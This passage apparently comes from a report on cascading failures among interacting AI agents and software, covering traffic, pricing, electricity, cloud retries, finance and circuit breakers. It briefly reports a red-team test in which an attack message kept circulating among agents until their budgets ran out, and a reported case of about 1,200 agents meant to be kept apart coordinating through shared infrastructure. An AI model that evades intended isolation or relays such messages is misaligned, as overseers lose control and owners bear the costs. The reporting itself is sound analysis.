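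With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the busy road spends 95.2 minutes and could cut that to 26.4 by being the only one to switch. The agents hardly ever switched, and none of the ten groups escaped the jam in 100 rounds. Agents built on Claude Haiku and Gemini also shifted away from the recommended road, but didn't settle on one road in the same way.

People given the same warning still split almost evenly between the roads. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people took the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Variety among the agents also shortened trips. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when every agent saw plain travel times, 95 when every agent saw the warning, and 65 when only five saw it.

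The game meets the first three conditions on the checklist, but its roads have no buffer to exhaust, so the jam wastes time every day without breaking anything.

The feature that agents share can be as minor as their data format, which a programmer is unlikely to think of as a safety decision. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle and let each one move after reading the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized when they read the positions as numerical summaries, but not when they read them as histograms. Claude agents did the reverse when the researchers made the agents influence each other more strongly.

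### Online pricing and shopping agents

The best-known real case outside finance happened on Amazon in 2011, when two sellers' programs drove up each other's prices for the same book. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed it when a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen worked out both sellers' pricing rules by watching the book's page. The first seller undercut the second by setting its price at 0.9983 times the second's (Chiodo and Müller give 0.9963, apparently a misprint). The second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, so each daily cycle multiplied the price by about 1.2684.

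Early on, Eisen saw the more expensive copy priced at $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles, each multiplying the price by 1.2684, would raise it about 6.70 times, to $23.7 million. This matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. If the first seller had used a multiplier of 0.9963, the price would have reached only about $23.3 million. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the other program lowered its price to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much.

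Neither program had an upper limit, but the loop took weeks to reach its peak, and either seller could have stopped it on any day. The risk depends on how fast the agents act compared with how often anybody checks on them. The spiral also did almost no harm, because buyers could ignore the offers. A similar spiral in something that software buys automatically, such as spare parts for a factory, could cost the buyer a significant amount of money before anyone noticed.

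Shopping agents could cause a run on a product with limited stock. Suppose thousands of agents have instructions to keep their owners supplied with a medicine. If they see stocks falling and order early, stocks fall further, and agents that were willing to wait now have a reason to order. Runs on investment funds work the same way, but nobody has yet documented AI agents causing a run on a product.

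*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, is the largest published test of a shopping market run by agents, but it did not test for cascades of this kind. Every customer and every business had its own language-model agent. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, asked about prices and amenities, received offers and paid. The customers and businesses were invented, with 33 customers and 99 businesses in a small market and 100 customers and 300 businesses in a larger one. A purchase had value only if it included everything the customer had asked for, and the customer's score was that value minus the price.

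Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score when the researchers gave them the three best matches. But as the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many appeared in the results.

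Every model also strongly favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time and almost never accepting the third. Being first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as being last, so businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their service.

These results bear on two items of the checklist, because models from different companies shared a habit that would reward speed. They don't show whether a cascade would follow, because the markets were static. Neither the agents nor the market had to adapt to earlier requests and outcomes, so a rush to one restaurant could not build on itself. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding repeated trade, learning and sudden shocks, which a test of cascades would need.

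### Electricity demand under software control

Electric car chargers that follow the same electricity price may all switch on in the same cheap hour to save money. A home charger typically draws 11 kilowatts, more than the peak demand of an ordinary house. Fifty cars charging together draw 550 kilowatts, compared with an evening peak of 143 kilowatts for 100 German households without car charging in one recent simulation.

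That simulation comes from *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), which also reviews 44 earlier studies. Almost all of them found that price-driven charging creates new peaks in local grids. Six used field experiments or smart-meter data, and five of those found new peaks, though few homes in the areas they covered had electric cars. The other 38 were simulations, and 34 of them fixed the electricity price in advance.

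A fixed price doesn't rise to discourage owners from all charging their cars in the same hour. Suppose three million cars each need an hour of charging. Power starts at 5 cents a unit at 2 a.m. and 6 cents at 3 a.m., and every million cars that charge in an hour add 1 cent to that hour's price. If owners look only at the starting prices, all three million cars charge at 2 a.m. If the price they see rises with demand, two million charge at 2 a.m. and one million at 3 a.m. Both hours then cost 7 cents, so no owner saves money by switching hours.

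In Hirth's simulation, half of the 100 households owned a car that charged when power was cheapest. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260% more than the growth in electricity use would explain. With prices that responded to charging, it rose by 5%. The cars also sent some stored power back to the grid, and the peak in that direction rose by 115% with fixed prices and fell by 6% with responsive ones.

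Electricity meets the condition that agents respond to each other's effects, but their responses stabilize the system. Each extra car charging in the cheap hour makes that hour less attractive to the rest, whereas each forced sale in a falling market causes more sales. This stabilizing effect would make *k* negative in the feedback multiplier for forced selling.

The brake can fail in two ways. Hirth assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how all the cars will respond, but mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't. A national price also doesn't reflect the load on each local grid. If a wealthy neighbourhood has a far higher share of electric cars than the country as a whole, charging them can overload the local transformer while barely changing the price.

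Chiodo and Müller describe a faster and larger failure, in which several electricity companies independently calculate that demand is lowest at 2 a.m. and all switch on their customers' devices then. British grid operators already deal with a surge when a popular television programme ends and viewers put the kettle on, but they can read the broadcast schedule in advance, and no such schedule exists for software that acts independently. If the 2 a.m. surge caused a blackout, the blackout could also cut the communication networks that the companies would need to switch the devices off again.

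This scenario is based on argument, and its events would have to happen faster than those in the charging studies. A transformer can tolerate a short overload, but a grid's supply and demand must balance from second to second. A price set the day before cannot correct an unpredicted surge.

Two experiments with language models concern the buffer. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents with spare power by day and a shortage at night shared an energy reserve. Each had instructions to maintain its own supply, and together they drew the reserve below a sustainable level, leaving less for all of them later.

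Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents built on small language models compete for a limited resource, such as charging slots. Agents that differed from one another and learned from experience almost never overloaded the resource when it had room for more than about half of them, but they overloaded it more often than identical simple agents did when it had room for fewer. Johnson concludes that a city with seven cars and two charging points should run the same cheap software in every car. However, the comparison favours the simple agents because they tried to connect at random with odds set to match the capacity, while the learning agents did not know the capacity.

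### Cloud services and retries

A cloud service runs on remote computers that many customers' programs use over the internet. When a request fails, the program that sent it usually tries again. If thousands of programs retry at the same time, they can keep the service down after the original fault is gone.

An invented service shows how. It can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 800 new ones. Turning a request away takes a tenth of the work of answering it, and every program that the service turns away tries again a second later. If *L* requests arrive in a second and *L* is more than 1,000, the service can answer

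(1,000 − 0.1*L*)/0.9.

After a two-second fault, 1,600 old requests and 800 new ones arrive together. The service answers about 844 of them, slightly more than the number of new requests, so the backlog begins to shrink. After a five-second fault, 4,800 requests arrive. The service spends so much work on rejections that it answers only about 578, and the backlog grows until somebody steps in. This happens when a fault lasts longer than 2.5 seconds, even though every customer's program follows a sensible rule and the fault in the service has been fixed.

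Language-model agents may also all choose the same alternative. In another experiment, from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had one job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could finish six jobs a round and server B two. The agents could see how many requests each server had accepted and rejected in the previous round.

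In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A, which finished six jobs. The ten agents that A had rejected all switched to B, which finished two. The remaining eight all went back to A, leaving two jobs for a fourth round. A good split between A and B would have finished every job in two rounds. When the researchers hid the request counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the groups finished sooner.

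Hiding the counts does not always help. In a second test, server A failed and then recovered while an out-of-date status report still listed it as unavailable. In one version of the test, agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74% of their deadlines with the counts hidden and about 20% with the counts visible, because they could see from a successful request in the counts that A was working again.

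News of a success could then cause crowding. In a further test, nine jobs remained, with room for six on A and two on B. After the Haiku agents learned that a request to A had succeeded, all nine chose A. Three failed and B went unused, although any one of the nine would have been certain to succeed by choosing B.

The servers in these tests had the same capacity no matter how many requests arrived, so the agents could waste capacity but couldn't bring a server down. Simpler programs have overloaded real servers, though. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a case in which crawlers, programs that collect web pages, competed to download training data for language models and accidentally took small code-hosting sites offline with traffic that looked like a deliberate attack.

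AI agents may also take over the repair work. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to let agents respond first when a service fails and call a person only if they get stuck. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system with extremely complex software. If several companies' repair agents responded to the same slowdown by moving work to the same spare servers, together they could overload those servers as well.

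### When one shared part breaks

Many computers can fail at once without interacting with each other. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines still needed repair by hand.

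The outage was as fast as a flash crash, but each computer failed because it received the same faulty file, not because of what another computer did. It would have failed even if no other computer had received the file. Testing a single affected machine could therefore have revealed the fault, which was not true of the feedback loop of 2010.

A shared part can also start an interaction failure. Suppose three companies supply AI models, each handling 70 units of work with capacity for 100. One has an outage, and its customers' agents automatically split their work equally between the other two. Each of those now faces 105 units of work and starts rejecting requests, and the retries add to its load. It is prudent for each customer to have a backup supplier, but when they all switch at once, they spread the outage to suppliers that were working normally.

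### Medical billing agents and insurers' agents

Hospitals send claims to insurers, which pay or reject them. A hospital's agent can learn which descriptions of a treatment get claims paid, and an insurer's agent can learn which descriptions to distrust. Each change by one side gives the other a reason to adapt.

The danger comes from claims that the two agents can't settle. Suppose the insurer's agent rejects a fraction *d* of the claims it receives, and the hospital's agent rewrites and resubmits every rejected claim. Without a limit, each claim would be submitted 1/(1 − *d*) times on average, the same formula as the feedback multiplier for forced selling. Suppose instead that a person reviews any claim rejected three times. With 10,000 new claims a day, ten reach a reviewer if the rejection rate is 10%, but 1,250 do if it is 50%. A department that can review 200 a day would then fall behind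 by more than 1,000 claims every day, delaying payments to the hospital.

Reviewers' time and the hospital's cash are both buffers that can run out. This case meets the speed condition less well. Agents could exchange claims in seconds, but a hospital can survive late payments for a while, and its managers have time to phone the insurer. A failure here would probably be a backlog that grows over weeks. The case rests on argument alone, and the rejection rates above are invented.

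### Military systems

Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describe how two states' cyber agents might make each other more aggressive. An attacking agent learns that aggressive attacks get through defences sooner, while a defending agent learns that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. If neither side has set limits or kept people in control, the exchange could escalate into cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

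As with the booksellers, small increases compound. If each side answers the other's last move with one that is 10% stronger, ten moves multiply the intensity by about 2.6. Officials have ten days to notice and call the other side if the moves come once a day, but only ten seconds if they come once a second. Faster agents use up the buffer, which here is the time leaders have to find out what is happening before they must act.

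Having a person approve each step slows the loop but may not stop it. Chiodo and Müller point out that systems which only advise commanders could still gradually escalate a conflict through a series of recommendations that each seem reasonable. They also note that military systems have one advantage over everyday software because the parties are states that can identify each other. Two governments can agree on limits in advance, whereas the two booksellers may not have known that their programs were interacting.

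There is no public record of AI agents starting such a spiral. The closest experiments are war games. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run imaginary countries, and all five models they tested escalated to some degree. The agents took turns, so the game tested their willingness to escalate but not whether events would move too fast for a commander to respond. Testing real military systems together would be harder than testing financial ones, because a military has strong reasons not to show a rival how its agents behave.

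### Large groups of agents in 2026

Two cases from 2026 involved many language-model agents on real computer systems, though neither was a clear-cut example of an interaction failure. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes security tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, exchanged messages and traded. In one test, one message passed around a group of six agents for more than twelve minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits, after more than 100 calls to AI models at their owners' expense.

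The testers had written the message as an attack, so the harm counts as misuse. But the agents kept the message circulating without further help, and they exhausted the buffer, which was their owners' budget. A harmless request to "pass this on" could spread in much the same way.

The other case began as a cyber exercise at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used shared infrastructure as a message board to divide up work, according to TECH+'s *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか OpenAIの事故で何が起きた？* (2026). This was coordination, not a cascade, but it weakens the assumption behind any checklist of this kind that checking a system's design will show whether its agents can affect each other. An engineer who had checked this design would have concluded that they could not.

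## How exposed financial markets are today

Most UK financial firms that regulators surveyed in 2026 used AI agents, but hardly any let them act broadly on their own. A crash driven mainly by AI agents therefore looks unlikely for now in markets where such firms do most of the trading. However, the surveys count firms, and none gives the share of trades that AI agents place.

### What the UK survey counted

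The most useful figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank's fourth such survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The two regulators published it on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents. The table converts the percentages in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) into approximate numbers of firms.

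| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except that a person must approve certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |
| Execute trades, including firms that only plan this for the next year | 9% at most | 9 at most |

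A firm can appear in several rows. The first four rows cover agents used for any purpose, most commonly office work or coding, so the 46% may include firms whose agents have nothing to do with markets. Only the last row is about trading, and it combines firms that already let agents execute trades with firms that expect to.

A small percentage of firms can still account for a large share of trading. Just before the 2010 flash crash, high-speed traders held roughly one in a thousand E-mini accounts but did a third of the trading, so a survey of account holders would have made high-speed trading look negligible. The UK survey also covers only firms that the two bodies regulate, so it would miss a hedge fund that trades British assets from abroad.

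Another survey seems to contradict this one. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That would be about 58% of all firms, against 2% in the UK survey. The most likely explanation is that the surveys used "autonomy" differently. If the word includes any agent that can act within set rules, the UK figure is at least 46%, and the gap is unsurprising. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which about 21% of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. That figure also covers all of finance, including customer service and compliance, so it doesn't measure the use of agents in trading alone.

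### Trading firms and asset managers

Evidence about trading itself comes mostly from reports by firms and their staff. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She relied on a practitioner review published by the Financial Markets Standards Board. In November the *Financial Times* reported that the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This presumably refers to newer AI, since ordinary programs were choosing and placing trades without anyone's approval long before 2010.

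Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of surveyed capital markets firms have generative AI in production. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reports that human traders think AI agents doing their job are "a long way off". They cite the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in this forecast. Their point about relationships is stronger for bonds, where a fund often negotiates a large trade with a dealer, than for shares and futures, which trade mainly through electronic order books.

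Human approval also protects a market less than it protects a firm. A manager who checks each recommendation may catch an order for a thousand times too many shares, but is less likely to reject a plausible recommendation to sell, and cannot see that a hundred other managers have just received the same one. If each of them approves nine out of ten such recommendations, about 90 will sell. Human review slows the selling, but most of the firms still make the same error.

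Firms share many suppliers. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 63% of industry respondents used systems they had built on outside companies' general-purpose models, and OpenAI was the most common provider. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Agents that support people's decisions, which 80% of firms use, may therefore contribute more to the risk of a shared mistake than the broadly autonomous agents that only 2% have deployed.

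The survey also found that the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported cloud and computing relationships. An outage at one of them could disable many firms at once. This exposure is different from reliance on the same models, since firms that share a cloud provider may run quite different ones.

### Retail investors

Large US institutions are trying to keep their customers' agents out. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026) collects statements several of them made in October 2026. Charles Schwab, a broker whose customers hold $13.3 trillion, was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in as customers. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the problem was outside agents that used customers' credentials and ran inside Schwab's systems beyond its control, not AI itself. Schwab plans instead to offer a supervised connection that would let outside models read balances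 and investment research but not transfer money.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems, and that customers who authorise one are responsible for that decision. Citigroup bars third-party agents from logging in to customers' accounts or making transactions directly on its digital banking platform. Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to help authorise any payment out of an account.

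Some private investors evidently have AI agents that act for them, since Schwab blocks such agents, but how many is unknown. These restrictions don't cover the whole market. Some brokers let customers connect their own software to place orders, and a language-model agent can use such a connection as easily as any other program.

The same article covers a dispute over whether AI agents could disrupt bank deposits without trading anything. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants might set off a kind of run by constantly moving customers' money to whichever account pays most. The average US current account pays about 0.1%, and banks use these cheap deposits to make loans. Some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3 to 5%. Charles Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, called the worry completely overblown, because better rates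 have long existed and customers can already switch online in minutes.

Scharf is right that the option isn't new. But many people leave their money where it is because they don't keep track of it, and an agent can do that for them. In a true run, this could remove the cushion that inattentive investors provide. The small fund described earlier still had some assets after a run because four of its ten investors never checked their accounts. If agents withdrew for all ten, the fund would be empty after eight withdrawals, and the last two investors would get nothing. Deposit insurance makes this kind of panic less likely at a bank, but it doesn't stop customers from leaving for a better rate.

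### Crypto markets

Crypto is probably the easiest market for an agent to trade in alone. Many exchanges take orders from software at any hour, and some let traders place orders without a broker. In *Alpha Arena*, a public contest that began in October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange without human approval.

The contest showed that agents can do this with real money, but $60,000 is tiny for such a market. Earlier that month, during the wave of forced liquidations, Hyperliquid had to close $641 million of positions in one minute. Nobody knows how much more private traders' agents hold, because crypto has no equivalent of the UK survey. However many agents there are, exposure here may well be higher than in shares, because traders can borrow far more against their stakes and market makers have no duty to stay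 in the market.

### How official assessments have moved

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set out how AI could threaten the financial system as a whole. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) lists the four areas the committee chose to monitor: the use of AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, its use in markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks.

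On 15 October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. The journalist Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall named herding and closer links between important markets, such as the UK government bond market, as possible future risks. That December, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, connected features of AI, such as its speed and the similarity between its models, to older sources of crisis, including common exposures and debt.

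Members of Parliament then criticised the Bank for a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected the charge in a letter of 1 April 2026, but her assessment of current risk was close to Hall's. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The outlook had changed, however, and she warned that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to deploy more advanced AI. The Financial Policy Committee had asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

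In the June speech, Breeden also said that it was probably unrealistic to keep a person involved in every action an agent takes, a protection on which most firms now rely. She said regulators now had to ask both whether each firm could use its models well and whether the system could observe and contain the resulting behaviour. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July, described the same shift from harm inside a single firm towards harm across the system, as firms and consumers delegate more to AI.

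*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view, expressed in November, that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. Hall had already said in 2024 that agents might learn to amplify shocks, so the November remarks are better read as expanding on that concern than as evidence that it has come true.

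The Bank of England's latest *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that recent incidents showed how hard agents are to control, individually and in groups. The committee treated this mainly as an operational risk for the firms that use them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also considered what might happen if many agents responded to similar information, and that it still regarded their use in systemically important functions as limited. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

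The committee identifies what amplified recent market falls. When AI-related shares dropped sharply after the US midterm elections, some hedge funds cut their borrowing and made the fall worse. In South Korea, leveraged exchange-traded funds also made falls worse by following their ordinary rules. Such a fund might hold $200 of shares for every $100 of investors' money. If shares fall by 5%, it has $190 of shares and $90 of investors' money, so it must sell $10 of shares to get back to two to one. Debt and selling rules also amplified earlier crashes, and they can do so without AI.

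Officials' view of the present has hardly changed in eighteen months, but their expectations have. They could be slow to notice a change in the present, because the UK survey runs only once every two years, with less formal conversations in between. Breeden noted in June that the length of software task AI models can complete had been doubling about every four months in 2024. At that rate, it would double six times between surveys, a 64-fold increase. Firms adopt technology much more slowly than laboratories improve it, but even a modest change in what firms allow AI to do could go unmeasured for a year or more.

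### Two crashes that nobody has confirmed

Some companies' blogs describe two crashes that AI agents supposedly caused in 2026, the "February Wick" and an "Agent Flash Crash" on 11 March. No regulator, exchange or established news organisation is known to have confirmed either. Three weeks after the supposed March crash, Breeden wrote to Parliament that advanced AI did not yet present a systemic risk.

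A small crash in an obscure token could have escaped official attention, so the lack of an official report doesn't prove that nothing happened. But a flash crash shows up in public price data, and anyone who claims that agents caused one should be able to name the market, show the trades and explain how they know what software placed them. Neither story should count as evidence until someone does this.

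### Are language models too slow to crash a market?

One reason to doubt the whole danger is that language models are slow. The fastest traders of 2010 reacted in milliseconds, while a language model usually takes seconds to answer and may take minutes if it reasons at length or looks things up. An agent that needed ten seconds for each decision could have made only one during the 14 seconds of hot-potato trading on 6 May 2010.

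The rest of the crash was slower. The plunge from 2:41 to the trading halt took four and a half minutes, long enough for the same agent to make 27 decisions. Even much slower agents can deepen a fall. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each agent had time to make only one or two decisions during the large seller's five-minute sale, yet the DeepSeek-based agents nearly doubled the fall.

Slowness helps by spreading sales out. Suppose 1,000 agents react to the same news by selling ten contracts each, and new buyers arrive for 200 contracts a second. If all the agents sell within one second, new buyers would need 50 seconds to absorb the 10,000 contracts, so the price drops steeply. If the agents' response times are spread evenly over a minute, they sell about 167 contracts a second, and the buyers can keep up.

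Delay can also make a pricing error worse, even when agents are trying to correct it. Suppose a share is $10 too cheap, and a group of agents buys enough each second to close half the gap they see. With current prices, the error soon disappears. If the agents' prices are ten seconds old, they keep seeing a $10 gap for ten seconds and push the price up by $5 each second. By the time they see the effect of their first purchases, the share is $40 too expensive.

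An AI agent can make a slow decision and leave fast software to place the orders, as the people at the mutual fund company did in 2010. An agent could make that decision in their place and use the same selling program. It could also write a new trading program, or change one number in an existing program that sends thousands of orders before the agent next checks it.

Standing orders can remove the protection that slow thinking provides. Suppose 1,000 agents spend a morning deciding when to sell a share, and most choose a 5% fall because it is a common round number. Each leaves an order with a broker, which does no harm at the time. If the price falls by 5% that afternoon, the brokers' computers carry out those orders almost simultaneously, without any further thought by the agents.

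The objection also applies only to language models. Q-learning programs, like those that learned to collude in the Wharton simulations, are slow to train, but once trained they choose an action by looking up a number in a table, which takes far less than a millisecond. Firms could use such programs at the trading speeds of 2010, and some of the Bank of England's warnings are about this broader class of learning systems.

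A crash involving language-model agents would probably start slowly and then speed up. Over minutes or hours, agents reading the same news would make similar decisions and begin to sell. People could notice and intervene at that stage, but they would have much less time once the price reached the levels at which the agents had set faster programs to act.

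## What could stop a cascade

Several safeguards could slow a cascade in US shares. Brokers' software checks orders before they reach the market, exchanges pause trading in one share and then in all of them, and officials can cancel the worst trades afterwards. Regulators introduced or rebuilt most of these safeguards after the 2010 flash crash. All of them apply to every order, whether from a person, a simple program or an AI agent.

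### Checks on orders and limits on firms

Since 2011 a US rule has required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. The software must reject orders that would exceed a customer's preset credit limit or whose price or size looks like a mistake. These checks are good at stopping accidents. Knight Capital's were inadequate, and in 2012 its faulty system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades.

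Checks that block only part of a mistaken order give limited protection. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices in several European countries briefly dropped.

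Order checks do much less against an interaction failure, in which each order is ordinary. In 2010, the mutual fund's program sold its 75,000 contracts in small batches, each of which would have passed a size check. Limits on each customer don't prevent large combined sales either. If a broker caps 1,000 customers at 1,000 shares a day each, their agents can still sell a million shares a day between them.

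A price condition might have helped more in 2010. If the program had been set to stop after a 3% fall in five minutes, it would have stopped at about 2:44, shortly before the final plunge. But the same setting in a market maker's software removes a buyer, as happened in the stock market a minute later.

### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

US exchanges began using price bands for individual stocks in 2013. A large company's stock normally can't trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the lowest offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

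The price band interrupts the loop in which sales use up the waiting buy orders at one price after another. A share that has averaged $100 cannot trade at $94, let alone at the penny prices of 2010, and the pause in trading gives buyers time to return. But the average follows the price down, so a share that lost 4% every five minutes would lose nearly 40% in an hour without triggering a pause.

The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015. Worries about China had already pushed down markets around the world, and the S&P 500 dropped about 5% soon after the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 securities, mostly exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

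When such a fund trades below the value of its holdings, arbitrageurs normally buy the fund and sell the holdings, which closes the gap. That morning many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, and trading in others had paused. Firms could not tell what the funds were worth or hedge what they bought, so many stopped buying. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26%, roughly five times as much as the index.

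The pauses added to the confusion because each one removed a price that firms used to value other securities. The bands also reset around the price at which a fund reopened, even if that price was far too low. With a 10% band, a fund worth $95 that reopened at $70 could rise only to $77 before it risked another pause. The bands therefore delayed some recoveries as well as falls. Exchanges later changed the reopening auctions so that a pause continues while buy and sell orders are badly out of balance.

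### Market-wide halts in March 2020

Circuit breakers are rules that pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, all US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% halt applies. Stopping all trading at once avoids part of the problem of August 2015, when firms had to value a fund while some of the stocks it held were trading and others weren't.

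In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which wasn't reached because the Dow fell just over 9% at its worst. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its low, so today's rule would have halted trading, but only late in the decline.

The 7% halt was first triggered in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt (New York) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
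| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it was when trading halted. The pandemic was real news and a halt can't make companies worth more, so the lower closes don't mean the halts failed. A halt can only give buyers time to arrive and traders time to check what is happening. The index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

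A 7% threshold is also too high to catch some of the damage that AI agents might do. The 1.41% fall that agents caused in Kohli's simulation, for example, would trigger a halt only if it came on top of another large fall.

### The magnet effect

A halt that traders can see coming may speed up the fall. Suppose the index is down 6.5% and a fund needs cash today. If the fund waits and the loss reaches 7%, it can't sell for 15 minutes and may then get a worse price, so it has a reason to sell now. When many traders reason this way, their sales trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) attributes it to traders' fear that they won't find buyers.

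In January 2016, for example, China had new rules that stopped the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, it reached the second within about two minutes, and the authorities suspended the rules that evening. Bad news about the currency was also driving sales, so the magnet effect may explain only part of the fall. But the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US thresholds, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to rush to sell.

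Statistical studies have produced conflicting evidence of a magnet effect. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes one study that found the effect near both upper and lower limits in 439 Taiwanese shares, and another that found it in Korea. But Arak and Cook found that US Treasury bond futures prices tended to turn back near a limit. Much of this research concerns daily price limits, which can prevent a trader from selling until the next day. A pause of five or 15 minutes gives traders less reason to rush, so the results may not apply to US halts.

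Comparisons between countries don't settle whether circuit breakers work either. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and also some of the largest cumulative losses. Three countries are too few to show that the breakers caused the losses, but the pattern suggests that a circuit breaker can spread a fall over several days without making it smaller.

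AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger, since any of them can look up the thresholds. Agents that learn from experience might discover that they do better by selling after a 6% fall, before the 7% halt, much as the learning agents in the fund experiment came to leave early. Kohli's simulation includes the 7% halt, but its agents follow fixed rules and don't try to sell before it.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

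Exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did on the evening of the 2010 flash crash. Cancellation comes too late to slow the fall, but it limits the losses that follow. An investor who sold a share for a penny gets the share back, and a price that lasted a few seconds doesn't push a borrower into default.

Canceling trades can also discourage the buyers that a crashing market needs. Suppose a firm buys a share for $35 during a crash and sells it for $80 as prices recover. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm still owes its customer a share. It may have to buy one for $98, which would turn its $45 profit into an $18 loss.

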